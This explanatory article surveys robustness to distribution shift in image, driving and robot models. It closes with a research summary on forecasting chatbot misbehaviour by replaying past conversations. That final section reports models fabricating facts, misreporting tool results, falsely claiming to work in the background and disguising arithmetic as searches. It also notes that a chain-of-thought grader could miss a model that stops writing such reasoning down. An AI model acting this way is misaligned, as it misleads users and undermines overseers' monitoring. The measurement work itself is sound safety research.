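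ImageNet-A is a collection of unaltered photographs that a standard classifier, ResNet-50, had got wrong. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to 0.5% on ImageNet-A, the score expected from guessing. Taori and colleagues found that among more accurate models, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Hendrycks and colleagues measured 2.2% for ResNet-50, 10.2% for a larger network and 45.4% for that larger network after training on Instagram images.

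The photographs were hard partly because of how they were selected. Some show objects that are hard for almost any classifier, but others were included because of weaknesses specific to ResNet-50, which a better model may not share. Much the same happened with Swag, a test of common sense about everyday situations, which also excluded questions that existing models could answer. When the test came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, a new language model, BERT, scored 86%.

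Unfiltered collections such as ImageNetV2 cause a smaller drop in accuracy at first, but later models have closed the gap much more slowly. A low score when a test is published is therefore a poor predictor of how long the test will remain useful.

ImageNet-C is becoming less useful as a test for a different reason. When it appeared, a model trained only on ImageNet would have had few similar images in its training data. Developers now train on huge collections from the web, which contain many blurred, noisy and badly compressed pictures. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched one such collection, LAION-400M, and easily found pictures that resembled ImageNet-C's distortions. A high score may therefore mean that a model can handle unfamiliar images, or only that its training data included images like those in the test.

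A test can also become less informative when developers prepare for it. Li and colleagues cite evidence that some augmentation methods did well on ImageNet-C only because their training images resembled its distortions. Taori and colleagues found that models trained on one distortion usually remained vulnerable to others, so a model prepared for ImageNet-C's 15 distortions might struggle with a new one.

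Training a model on the distortions used to test it is a problem only for some uses of the test. If a developer wants to know whether her model can read blurred road signs, a good result is valid even if the model was trained on blurred signs. But if she is using blur as a stand-in for changes nobody has thought of, that training spoils the test. Researchers still rely on ImageNet-C, and *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey of methods that adjust a model while it is in use, includes it among the field's benchmarks.

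### Mosaics, stickers and nineteen students

Li and colleagues responded by designing distortions that would be rare even on the web. Their test, also called LAION-C, has six of them, each at five strengths:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with a tiny photograph of a similar colour.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture as short coloured strokes.
- Glitched shifts strips of the picture sideways and misaligns the colours.
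- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.
- Geometric shapes covers the picture with up to 1,000 circles, stars and squares.
- Stickers covers it with up to 1,200 small patches cut from other photographs.

The task is to sort objects into 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, so a random guess is right about 6% of the time. The researchers applied every distortion at every strength to 273 photographs from each class, which gave about 131,000 images. They set the strengths so that the easiest images were almost trivial to classify, and on the hardest either people or one standard model did no better than chance.

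They also checked that the distortions had not destroyed the objects. After training on 336,000 images with the same distortions, one model's accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines, so the images evidently still contained enough information. The check also shows how quickly LAION-C would stop being a useful test if developers trained on it, which its creators ask them not to do.

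For comparison with people, 19 university students in a dark cabin looked at each picture for two and a half seconds, then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They could earn a bonus for accuracy. Each student saw 600 pictures with two of the six distortions. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five strengths.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best reported model |
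|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 |

Across all six distortions, the best single model averaged 67.5%, the best people 55.2% and the average person 47.0%. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, general-purpose models that their makers have since replaced, scored 54.1% and 50.2%. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%. The large web-trained models had probably never seen pictures like these, so their lead over ResNet-50 suggests that, besides having seen more blur, they have become better at handling unfamiliar images in general.

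The overall comparison with people depends heavily on which distortions the researchers chose. The best people and the best models were close on the first three in the table, and the models' large lead comes entirely from the other three. A test with five kinds of mosaic and one checkerboard might have favoured the students. The time limit may also have mattered, since someone with a minute to study a picture might find the dog behind the stars.

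Models and people also made different mistakes. Li and colleagues measured how often a model and a person were both right or both wrong on the same picture, on a scale from 0 (no more agreement than chance) to 1 (complete agreement). Most models scored between about 0.15 and 0.45. On the sticker pictures, some models probably used the background to identify the object. The strongest version covers about 92% of the object, and a model may recognise a boat from the water still visible around it.

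### Do strange distortions matter in use?

Car cameras don't produce mosaics of tiny photographs like those in LAION-C, so developers can't use a LAION-C score to predict how a model will do on any particular road. Li and colleagues present the distortions as a proxy for challenges that a model hasn't met before. This is reasonable, because testers can't collect examples of a change that nobody has foreseen. But it assumes that a model that copes with one kind of unfamiliar image is more likely to cope with others, and the results from France are a reason not to take that for granted.

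There is some evidence that resistance to one set of artificial distortions carries over to another. The rankings of 40 models on LAION-C and ImageNet-C agreed fairly well. If two of the models were picked at random, the same one would do better on both tests about 83% of the time. A more relevant check would repeat Taori and colleagues' comparison to see whether models that do better on LAION-C than their ordinary accuracy predicts also do better on photographs from new places.

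The sticker pictures in LAION-C give one reason to doubt that resistance to distortions carries over to real change. A model can score on them by identifying a hidden boat from the water around it, but relying on the water could make it miss a boat on a trailer in a car park. In that case, a high score would reflect a reliance on background that hurts the model when the background changes, which is a very common kind of natural shift.

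Some artificial distortions also occur in deployed systems. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 models that answer questions about pictures, using 49 kinds of alteration. The largest losses, of up to 34 points, came from alterations such as enlarging an image or warping it slightly. Software routinely resizes pictures before passing them to a model, so a developer could cause this kind of failure by changing one line of code, and the artificial test would then match the real change almost exactly.

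Saxena and colleagues also found that how damaged a picture looks to people is a poor guide to how much the distortion will affect a model. Strong darkening lowered scores by an average of 1.6 points on one set of questions, while a mild blur that imitates textured glass lowered them by 8.1. Turning the picture upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 adjustable distortions did at full strength. A tester who judged the distortions by eye would probably have focused on less harmful ones.

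Matching the strength of an artificial distortion to a real one is just as hard. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) points out that studies of artificial distortions and studies of real cameras define and group image damage differently. A developer who knows that her model performs well in level 3 artificial fog still has to work out what level 3 corresponds to on a real road.

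### Real and artificial rain

*GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct recent comparison. It tested 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on questions about driving videos, such as whether the car had stopped for a red light. One part of the test uses clear videos to which the researchers added rain, snow, fog or darkness. The other uses 572 clips filmed in real bad weather or at night, with three questions about each.

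On the artificial part, which also includes everyday videos with other distortions, accuracy on the undistorted videos again explained most of the differences between models. That accuracy ranged from about 65% to 88%, while the distortions lowered every model's accuracy by between 7.8 and 11.4 points. Choosing a more accurate model would usually have helped more than choosing the one with the smallest drop.

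The rankings changed on the real footage. MiniCPM-V 4.5 did better than Cosmos-Reason2, a model of the same size, in all four kinds of artificial weather, leading by about 64% to 61% in rain, but Cosmos-Reason2 did better in all four real conditions. A developer who relied on artificial weather to choose between the two for a car would have picked the wrong one.

The fake rain may not explain the difference, because the two sets of clips also differ in other ways. The artificial part uses videos from a collection of road accidents, while the real part uses footage from several other driving collections. The researchers generated most of the questions for the first part automatically, but people wrote or revised the questions for the second. MiniCPM-V might be better at questions about accidents. To isolate the effect of the rain, researchers would need to film the same streets wet and dry,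 add artificial rain to the dry footage, and ask the same questions about all three versions.

Bad weather is still a problem for newer commercial models. GPT-6 Luna, which came third among the commercial models on the real footage, answered 84.7% of the questions correctly in rain and 79.8% in snow. In both conditions it did slightly worse on the simplest questions than on the medium-difficulty ones. The simplest questions are often about things like whether a car has to stop, so an average over all three levels can hide the mistakes that matter most to a driver.

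Although tests with artificial weather ranked those two models wrongly, the artificial data was useful for training. When He and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model, on the artificial part, its accuracy on the real footage rose from 76.7% to 81.1%, or about 75 more correct answers out of 1,716. The gain doesn't prove that practice with fake rain helped, because the model also got thousands of practice questions about videos. Training a second copy on the same videos without the distortions would separate the two effects.

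## How does training use each kind of variation?

Training can use variation by adding varied examples, as He and colleagues did with artificial rain and snow, or by changing the objective, the quantity that training minimises. Some objectives average the loss over all the variation in the data. Others give the most weight to whatever the model handles worst, or penalise the model for using clues that work in one place and fail in another.

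### The average and the worst group

Suppose a developer wants software that tells waterbirds from land birds. In 95% of her photographs the bird appears against its usual background, and in the other 5% it doesn't, as with a duck in a wood or a robin over a lake. She tests two candidate models on held-out photographs. Model A misclassifies 2% of the usual scenes and 40% of the unusual ones, probably because it relies on the background. Model B misclassifies 6% of the usual scenes and 10% of the unusual ones.

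Most training pools all the data and minimises the average loss:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

If each mistake counts as a loss of 1, model A's average loss is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 40% = 3.9%, and model B's is 6.2%. A is therefore the better choice as long as unusual scenes stay rare, but B makes fewer mistakes once they make up more than about 12% of the photographs. If they make up half, A gets 21% wrong and B 8%. A developer who relies on the average needs plenty of unusual scenes in her training data before such scenes become common in use.

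Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average with the largest loss in any group:

minimise over f: max over g of L_g(f)

Here L_g(f) is the average loss in group g. The worst group's loss is 40% under A and 10% under B, so B scores better on this objective. A model C that got 9% wrong in both groups would score better still, even though it would make almost 50% more mistakes than B overall. The method can therefore lower overall accuracy. It also requires someone to label the group of every training example, and it gives no extra weight to a group that nobody thought of, such as birds at dusk.

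Large networks cause a further difficulty because they can fit every training photograph, usual or unusual. The training loss is then close to zero in both groups, so the worst-group objective has little left to improve, even though the model still fails on new photographs of unusual scenes. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) got group DRO to work by limiting how closely the network fit the training data, either by stopping training early or by penalising large parameters more heavily than usual. Worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and a language task, and average accuracy stayed high.

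### Rules that hold everywhere

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) tries to stop the model from using the background at all. It needs data from several environments, such as different nature reserves. One part of the model, φ, turns a picture into features, and a simple classifier, w, turns the features into an answer. The objective is

minimise over φ and w: Σₑ Lₑ(w∘φ), where w is also the best classifier for φ in every environment e taken alone

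Suppose waterbirds and land birds are equally common, and 95% of the birds in one reserve appear against their usual background, compared with 80% in another. A bird seen against water then has a 95% chance of being a waterbird in the first reserve and an 80% chance in the second. No single classifier that uses the background is best in both, so the background fails the condition. Beak shape meets the condition if it predicts the type of bird correctly 90% of the time in both reserves.

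In practice, the algorithm adds to the ordinary loss a penalty multiplied by λ, a number the developer chooses. The penalty is larger when adjusting w for each environment separately would reduce the loss more. We can't tell from the error rates of A and B which would score better under IRM, because that depends on the clues they use. A cruder penalty on the gap between groups shows the effect of λ. If the objective is the average error plus λ times the gap, A scores 3.9 + 38λ and B scores 6.2 + 4λ, so B has the lower, and so better, score once λ exceeds about 0.07.

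*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) argues that a penalty can also hurt accuracy, on familiar and new data alike, because minimising it together with the ordinary loss can leave that loss higher than it needs to be. The paper proposes reducing the penalty only as far as possible without raising the ordinary loss.

### 45,900 networks

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tested whether specialised objectives do better than the plain average on new sources of data. Both had co-invented IRM, so they had no obvious reason to favour ordinary training. Their testbed, DomainBed, contains seven image collections, each split into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They trained on all but one domain, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for every domain. They compared ordinary training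 with eight specialised methods, giving each method 20 random choices of settings. They ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

The table gives average accuracy in the hidden domains, in percent, for three ways of choosing the settings.

| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training domains | 67.0 | 66.0 | 65.5 |
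| Each training domain left out in turn | 63.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 |
| Examples from the hidden domain | 68.9 | 69.2 | 68.4 |

On average over seven collections, none of the eight methods beat ordinary training by more than one point, whichever way the researchers chose the settings. But there was one large difference in a collection of handwritten digits, where each digit's colour is correlated with the answer and the correlation changes from one domain to the next. When the researchers chose settings with examples from the hidden domain, IRM got 70.2% right and ordinary training 58.5%. When they used held-out examples from the training domains, the scores were 51.8% and 52.0%. IRM could apparently learn to rely less on colour, but a developer without data from the new domain had no way to tell which settings achieved this. D'Amour and colleagues found the same limitation in held-out tests.

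DomainBed's ordinary training also used engineered variation. Every method trained on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of the pictures, except on the digits. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that these altered copies, along with a larger network and careful tuning, explain why their plain average outscored the specialised methods in earlier papers. They also question whether some of the tests are realistic, since someone who needed to classify cartoons could label a few.

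A larger comparison supports their main finding. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained over 100,000 models with up to three kinds of shift at once. On real shifts in pictures from wildlife cameras, satellites and hospital microscopes, augmentation helped only when the network was pretrained on ImageNet, a large and varied dataset. A plain pretrained ResNet-18 averaged 61.6%. IRM lowered that to 57.9%, group DRO raised it to 64.4%, and four standard augmentation schemes raised it to between 66.5% and 70.3%. Without pretraining, the plain network scored 53.9% and all four augmentation schemes did worse.

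### When a misleading clue can be removed

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, worked out when methods like IRM can succeed. They describe each input by d numbers, of which k dimensions carry the stable information and the rest carry misleading clues. A quantity γ measures how much the misleading clues differ between environments. In their main model, where environments differ only in how the clues depend on the label, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

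k(d − k) / (|E| γ²)

Here |E| is the number of environments. Halving γ quadruples the data required. Doubling the number of environments halves the data required from each, so the total stays the same. A developer therefore gains little by adding a tenth nature reserve that resembles the other nine. If γ is zero, no amount of data is enough. In the bird example, this would happen if 90% of birds in every reserve appeared against their usual background, because the background would then look as dependable as the beak.

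The environments also have to differ in enough ways. If photos from ten reserves have different backgrounds but always show waterbirds in morning light, a model cannot learn from them that the light is misleading. Zhou and colleagues prove that, in the general case, d − k + 1 suitably different environments are nearly always enough, where d is the number of dimensions and k is the number of stable ones. With 20 dimensions, four of them stable, that is 17 environments. Fewer can be enough if the clues have a simpler structure.

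Even with enough data, finding the stable features may take too much computing. Zhou and colleagues construct cases that an exhaustive search would solve but no fast algorithm could, provided that a related search problem is as hard as they assume. Nobody has proved that assumption. In their experiments on artificial data, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method. They also identify four situations in which efficient methods should work:

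- Only a few features carry the stable information.
- A contrast between environments that is easy to compute clearly separates stable from misleading features.
- The misleading features' correlations with the label visibly change between environments, while those of the stable features don't.
- Stable and misleading features are uncorrelated within each environment, so the developer can check features one at a time.

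This helps to explain why specialised methods did so little in DomainBed but do better elsewhere. In a bird dataset like the example above, the background is a single strong clue that misleads the model. With a strong bias in the data, ordinary training got 68% right in the worst group, IRM 74% and group DRO 79%. When the researchers removed the shared bias, the three methods scored 84%, 86% and 87%. Better data helped ordinary training more than either change of objective did, although few developers can remove a bias so completely. Before blaming the algorithm, a developer can measure how much each feature's correlation with the label varies between her environments. If it hardly varies, she should collect data somewhere different.

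### Where CLIP's robustness came from

CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, is the best-known example of a model made more robust by more varied data. Most ImageNet models lost about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, the repeat of the ImageNet test set, but CLIP lost only 6. It differed from earlier models in so many ways that the cause was unclear. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five explanations: the amount of data, its source, the captions used in training, the text prompts used in testing, and CLIP's loss function, which rewards it for matching each image to its own caption. They thought Taori and colleagues' experiments with subsets of ImageNet had already ruled out the amount of data.

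To test the effect of captions, the researchers recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one model to match these photographs to their captions and another to predict the usual class labels. Both models were about as robust as ordinary ImageNet models of the same accuracy, and far less robust than CLIP. Giving the caption model CLIP's language component made it more accurate but did not improve its robustness relative to its accuracy.

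The researchers then tried to reproduce the robustness without a language model, using 15 million Flickr images on which CLIP-style training was known to produce it. They first trained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million whose text contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. The network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP-style training, and its effective robustness was similar. Changing the prompts made no real difference, and other loss functions of CLIP's type gave little or no robustness when the training images came from ImageNet.

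That left the source of the images as the main explanation. Fang and colleagues attribute the effect to greater diversity, but they compared whole datasets, so their experiments don't show which images helped. Captions still matter indirectly, because they let developers use millions of varied images that nobody has sorted into classes.

This robustness appears to depend on what the web already contains. Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, trained a copy of CLIP to partly forget several styles of picture, including sketches and clip art. A second copy had the same extra training without the forgetting. The copy that forgot scored 45.5% on sketches and 53.0% on clip art, compared with 57.2% and 67.0% for the second copy. The forgetting also lowered performance on 33 other datasets by 4.2 points, so it affected more than the targeted styles. But the larger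 losses on sketches and clip art suggest that CLIP did well on them partly because its training data contained many such pictures. Pooling data on this scale requires a great deal of computing, and it can't supply pictures from cameras that don't exist yet.

### Training on altered inputs

Augmentation doesn't have to wait for the world to produce examples. The developer picks a set of alterations, draws an alteration t at random each time, and minimises the average loss on the altered copies:

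(1/n) Σ E_t[ℓ(f(t(xᵢ)), yᵢ)]

The copies need no new labels, but the developer has to choose alterations that leave the right answer unchanged. Turning a picture of a cat upside down leaves the label correct, but turning a 6 upside down makes it a 9.

The previous section suggested that augmentation helps when it damages the same features as the later change. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found a way to measure this resemblance. They took nine simple alterations, five of shape or position and four of colour, and formed all 512 possible combinations. They then trained networks with these combinations and tested them on 15 distortions. To compare an alteration with a distortion, they fed altered pictures to a separate network and recorded the average change in its internal values, v. The distance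 between an augmentation scheme and a distortion c is

minimum over alterations a of ‖v(a) − v(c)‖

They estimated this minimum from 100,000 sampled alterations, so a scheme counts as close if even one sample resembles the distortion. For 12 of the 15 distortions, closer schemes tended to give lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6. For example, none of the schemes included motion blur, but some overlaid slightly shifted copies of a picture, which looks much like blur, and these schemes reduced error on blurred pictures, while colour changes did not. A small share of similar examples was enough in an experiment that mixed noise with blur, where error on noisy pictures stayed low until almost none of the training pictures were noisy.

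Mintun and colleagues next built ten new distortions that were unlike those in ImageNet-C but equally hard for a plain network. Patch Gaussian, which adds patches of noise to training pictures, had reduced the error by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but reduced it by only 1.1 on the new distortions. AugMix's improvement fell from 8.9 points to 5.3, and the combination of AugMix and DeepAugment lost nearly half its benefit. The broad schemes therefore kept more of their benefit than the narrow one, but ImageNet-C scores overstated how well any of them would handle an unfamiliar distortion.

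The researchers didn't test natural shifts, but they suggest that resemblance could explain why Hendrycks and colleagues saw robustness carry over to such shifts and Taori and colleagues mostly didn't. A developer who has sample pictures from a new camera could use the same distance to compare them with her alterations before training.

Adversarial training replaces the random alteration with the most harmful one:

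minimise over f: (1/n) Σ max over δ in Δ of ℓ(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

The set Δ contains the changes that the developer allows, such as shifting each pixel by a tiny amount. Suppose a sticker could go in five places on a road sign, and the loss is 0.1 for four of them and 2.0 for the fifth. Augmentation would minimise the average loss, 0.48, whereas adversarial training would minimise the highest, 2.0. Group DRO also minimises a maximum, but it takes the maximum over a few groups that occur in the data instead of searching for the worst change to each input.

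If the search takes ten steps, each round of training needs about eleven times as much computation as usual. Adversarial training also tends to lower ordinary accuracy, whereas Mintun and colleagues note that making a model robust to blur and similar distortions often raises that accuracy slightly. The earlier results on video frames and real blur suggest that the protection extends only to changes in or near Δ.

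### Robots that practise in simulators

Robots need engineered variation more than image classifiers do, because the web contains few recordings of robot arms with the correct movements attached. In a randomised simulator, the developer draws the settings s, such as friction, lighting and the position of a cup, from a distribution p that she has chosen. She then trains a policy π, the program that turns camera images into movements, to minimise its average loss over the settings:

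E_{s∼p}[L(π, s)]

Researchers hope that the real world will look like one more draw from p. Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* that choosing suitable ranges can take a lot of human effort. If the range of friction is too narrow, the real table's friction may lie outside it. If the range is too wide, the robot may learn a clumsy grip that works on both ice and rubber.

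Maddukuri and colleagues therefore mixed simulated demonstrations with real ones. Their objective is

α L_sim(π) + (1 − α) L_real(π)

where α is the share of simulated examples in each batch. The policy learns to imitate the demonstrated movements. *HyperSim* (2026) uses the same formula, in which α = 1 means training on simulation alone.

Researchers tested six tasks on a robot arm and a humanoid, with 20 to 50 real demonstrations per task. Policies trained only on these demonstrations succeeded 45.3% of the time. Adding simulations that roughly copied each task raised this to 81.1%, and also adding older simulations of other tasks raised it to 83.2%. Part of the gain comes from one task, closing a cupboard door, where success rose from 10% to 100%. On the other five, the average still rose from 52% to 80%. Simulation also helped with things missing from the real demonstrations. When the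 humanoid had to pick up unfamiliar objects instead of the usual cup, its success rate rose from 10% to 80%.

Success depended on the share of simulated data, α. With 20 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations of the cup task, the best α was 99%, close to the 98% that simply pooling the demonstrations would give. At higher values, success fell from 95% to as low as 60%, so the few real demonstrations were useful. When the simulated camera was positioned so that its view did not match the real camera's, success on the same task fell to 70%.

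Real demonstrations don't always improve the mixture. In *Zero-HLM*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) scanned a real room with a smartphone, rebuilt it in a simulator, and varied where the robot and objects started. They trained a humanoid on three tasks, such as carrying a basket and closing a cabinet door with its foot on the way, and ran 20 real trials of each.

| Demonstrations per task | Successful trials out of 60 |
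|---|---|
| 100 real | 28 |
| 100 simulated | 26 |
| 800 simulated | 40 |
| 100 real and 800 simulated | 32 |

A simulated demonstration was therefore worth about as much as a real one, and 800 simulated ones clearly beat 100 real ones. The lower score for the mixture could be chance, since the gap is eight trials out of 60. But a smaller experiment suggests a reason. The researchers trained a policy to pick up a banana with 25 real and 25 simulated demonstrations that covered different parts of a table. It succeeded in six of ten trials. They then had the real robot repeat the simulated movements and replaced the simulated pictures with real ones. A policy trained on the new data succeeded in all ten. Evidently the simulated movements were good enough, and the difference in appearance between simulated and real pictures had caused the failures.

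In new situations, such as a different starting point or a different object, the policy trained on real demonstrations succeeded in 23% of trials and the one trained on simulation in 69%. The simulated demonstrations included these situations and the real ones didn't, so the result doesn't show how simulated data compares with real data of equal variety. It does show why developers use simulators, where moving a table takes no effort. Fifty demonstrations of every task took about 4 hours on the real robot and 2.4 in simulation, but rebuilding the room and its objects in simulation took another 7. Ignoring the time needed to set up the real scene, simulation would start to save time at roughly 220 demonstrations per task.

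### What robot models still fail on

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested 17 current robot policies on simulated tabletop tasks, many of which the best policies had almost mastered. It added 22 kinds of change made before the robot started and 20 that happened while it was working, such as an object moving or the camera failing. The policies' success rates ranged from 64% to 98.5% without changes, 34% to 71% with changes made in advance, and 35% to 82% with changes during the task. Some policies made grasping motions when the object was no longer there, or reached for the place where it had usually been in training.

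Policies did much worse when two changes were combined. The policy π0.5 succeeded 70% of the time under one change and 92.5% under another. If the two changes caused failures independently, it would have succeeded about 65% of the time under both, but it succeeded only 12.5% of the time. Four other policies scored between 9% and 13% on the same combination. The test has eight tasks, so a policy that always succeeded at one and always failed at the rest would score 12.5%. The combination may therefore make most of the tasks nearly impossible, in which case the scores are of little use for comparing policies.

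The benchmark's designers also trained π0.5 on changed situations, using ten demonstrations for each of eight tasks, and tested it on tasks left out of this extra training. Average success across five kinds of change rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. About two-thirds of that gain came from obstacles in the robot's path, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. The other four kinds improved by between 2 and 13 points. When the camera had moved, success rose only from 8.1% to 20.8%, even though training had included moved cameras.

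## Can past conversations predict a chatbot's misbehaviour after release?

Chatbot developers have far more records of ordinary use than robot developers do, and OpenAI uses its ChatGPT records to forecast how a new model will behave. Its researchers take users' real conversations with an older model, have the unreleased model write the next reply, and count how often it misbehaves. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues described this method, which they call deployment simulation, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026). They tested it on GPT-5 series models, which OpenAI has since superseded.

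Replayed conversations keep roughly the usual mix of requests, so the share of bad replies can be used without reweighting to forecast how often users will encounter a failure. Most safety tests, like red teaming, can't provide this forecast because they use prompts that somebody wrote or selected as likely to cause trouble.

### From an old conversation to a forecast

The researchers take a large random sample of user messages from past ChatGPT conversations. Suppose a user asked for help with a household budget and, three messages later, asked ChatGPT to look up mortgage rates. If the sample includes the message about mortgages, the researchers delete everything after it and have the new model write its own reply, in an environment that resembles the real product as closely as possible.

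An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI isn't already tracking, and the researchers add any important ones to their list. For each kind, they write instructions for a grader, a language model that checks replies for that misbehaviour. They finalise these instructions before making the forecast, which is the share of replies that the grader flags. If OpenAI releases the model, they run the same grader on real conversations with it and compare the share flagged there with the forecast.

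Freezing the grader prevents a change in the measurement from looking like a change in the model. But if the grader can't recognise some form of deception, it will find none of it before or after release, and the forecast will look perfect. Several categories also depend on the grader's reading of the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. A reply counts as "fabricated facts" if the model presents something as true after indicating in its reasoning that it isn't, so a model that stopped writing such thoughts down would appear to have improved even if its replies hadn't changed.

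The simulation stops after one reply because the recorded user can't respond to the new model's reply. Log replay for self-driving cars has the same weakness, which produced crashes that no real driver would have caused. Stopping early avoids such artefacts but misses any misbehaviour that develops as a user and a model react to each other. In preliminary experiments, simulating further turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

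### Twenty kinds of misbehaviour

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content that OpenAI doesn't allow, such as hate speech or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine concern dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search or claiming to be working in the background. All of them are uncommon, with rates from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies in real use of GPT-5.4.

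The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a collection of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The prompts cover nine of the content categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those 13, and Challenging Prompts did so in seven.

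Extremist content accounts for much of that gap. Its rate changed substantially at all three releases, but Challenging Prompts drew no extremist replies from any model, so they predicted no change and were wrong all three times. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven. In the 14 cases where the real rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in eight and Challenging Prompts in nine, so neither did much better than chance.

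The researchers made forecasts without having seen the outcomes only for GPT-5.4. Four of the 13 large changes came from that release. The simulation got all four right, and Challenging Prompts got two. The researchers registered their first forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The revised forecasts are a fair test of the method, but they came too late to inform the decision to release GPT-5.4.

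The forecasts were often close. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7. The best example is a model misreporting what a tool returned or inventing a result. GPT-5.2 did this 65 times per 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast a rate of 198 for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 207.

### Compared with assuming no change

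A developer could skip the simulation and assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues had predicted that their method would beat this simple forecast. To compare the two, they used a standard penalty for probability forecasts. If the forecast rate is p and the grader later flags K of N real replies, the penalty per reply is

−(1/N) [K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]

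The penalty is smallest when p equals the real rate, K/N. The simulation had the lower penalty in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about 66% of the time. The blind test therefore gave no evidence that the simulation was better overall.

Two large errors outweighed the success on lying about tools. The simulation forecast fabricated facts in 127 of every 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 322. GPT-5.2's rate of 268 would have been a much better guess. The second error was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. GPT-5.2 had done this 11 times per 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast a fall to 1.7, but the rate rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams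 and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

The simulation was more accurate than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. This split favours the simulation, because the no-change forecast is by definition wrong by at least that factor in the 11 categories. Developers also don't know in advance which categories will change. But they mainly need to know whether a release will make something worse, and a no-change forecast can never predict that.

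The researchers also turned the Challenging Prompts results into forecasts of real rates by fitting a line for each category to data from three earlier models. The simulation did better than these forecasts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). It had done better in eight (p = 0.006) before the researchers corrected a programming error that had weakened those forecasts. They found the error after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat the final result as confirmation of their hypothesis.

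### Unrealistic replays and changing users

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product or because users start asking for different things. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment as well as on those from GPT-5.2's. Write r(5.4→5.2) for its rate of misbehaviour when it replays GPT-5.2's conversations, r(5.4→5.4) for its rate when it replays its own, and r(5.4) for the real rate. Then

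r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

The left-hand side is the forecast divided by the true rate. In the first bracket, only the conversations differ, so it measures the effect of changing users. In the second, the model and the kind of conversation stay the same, so any difference comes from the simulator. The two effects can cancel and make the forecast exactly right by accident, for example if the simulator halves the rate of some misbehaviour but the old conversations provoke it twice as often as the new ones.

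The simulator caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulator, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of only about 2.5. Since the forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, the simulator must have contributed a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulator's software generated replies differently from ChatGPT's, a problem they say they have since fixed. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulator, even though they can't stop users from changing.

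However, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were successive versions of the same product, and only weeks separated the two samples of conversations. A release that gives users a new tool could change their requests far more. For a typical category of misbehaviour, rates also varied more from week to week within one deployment than from one model to the next. Some of this variation may have come from OpenAI's changes to the model's standing instructions, but it still suggests that developers should replay the most recent conversations available rather than several months' worth.

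### Imitating the tools

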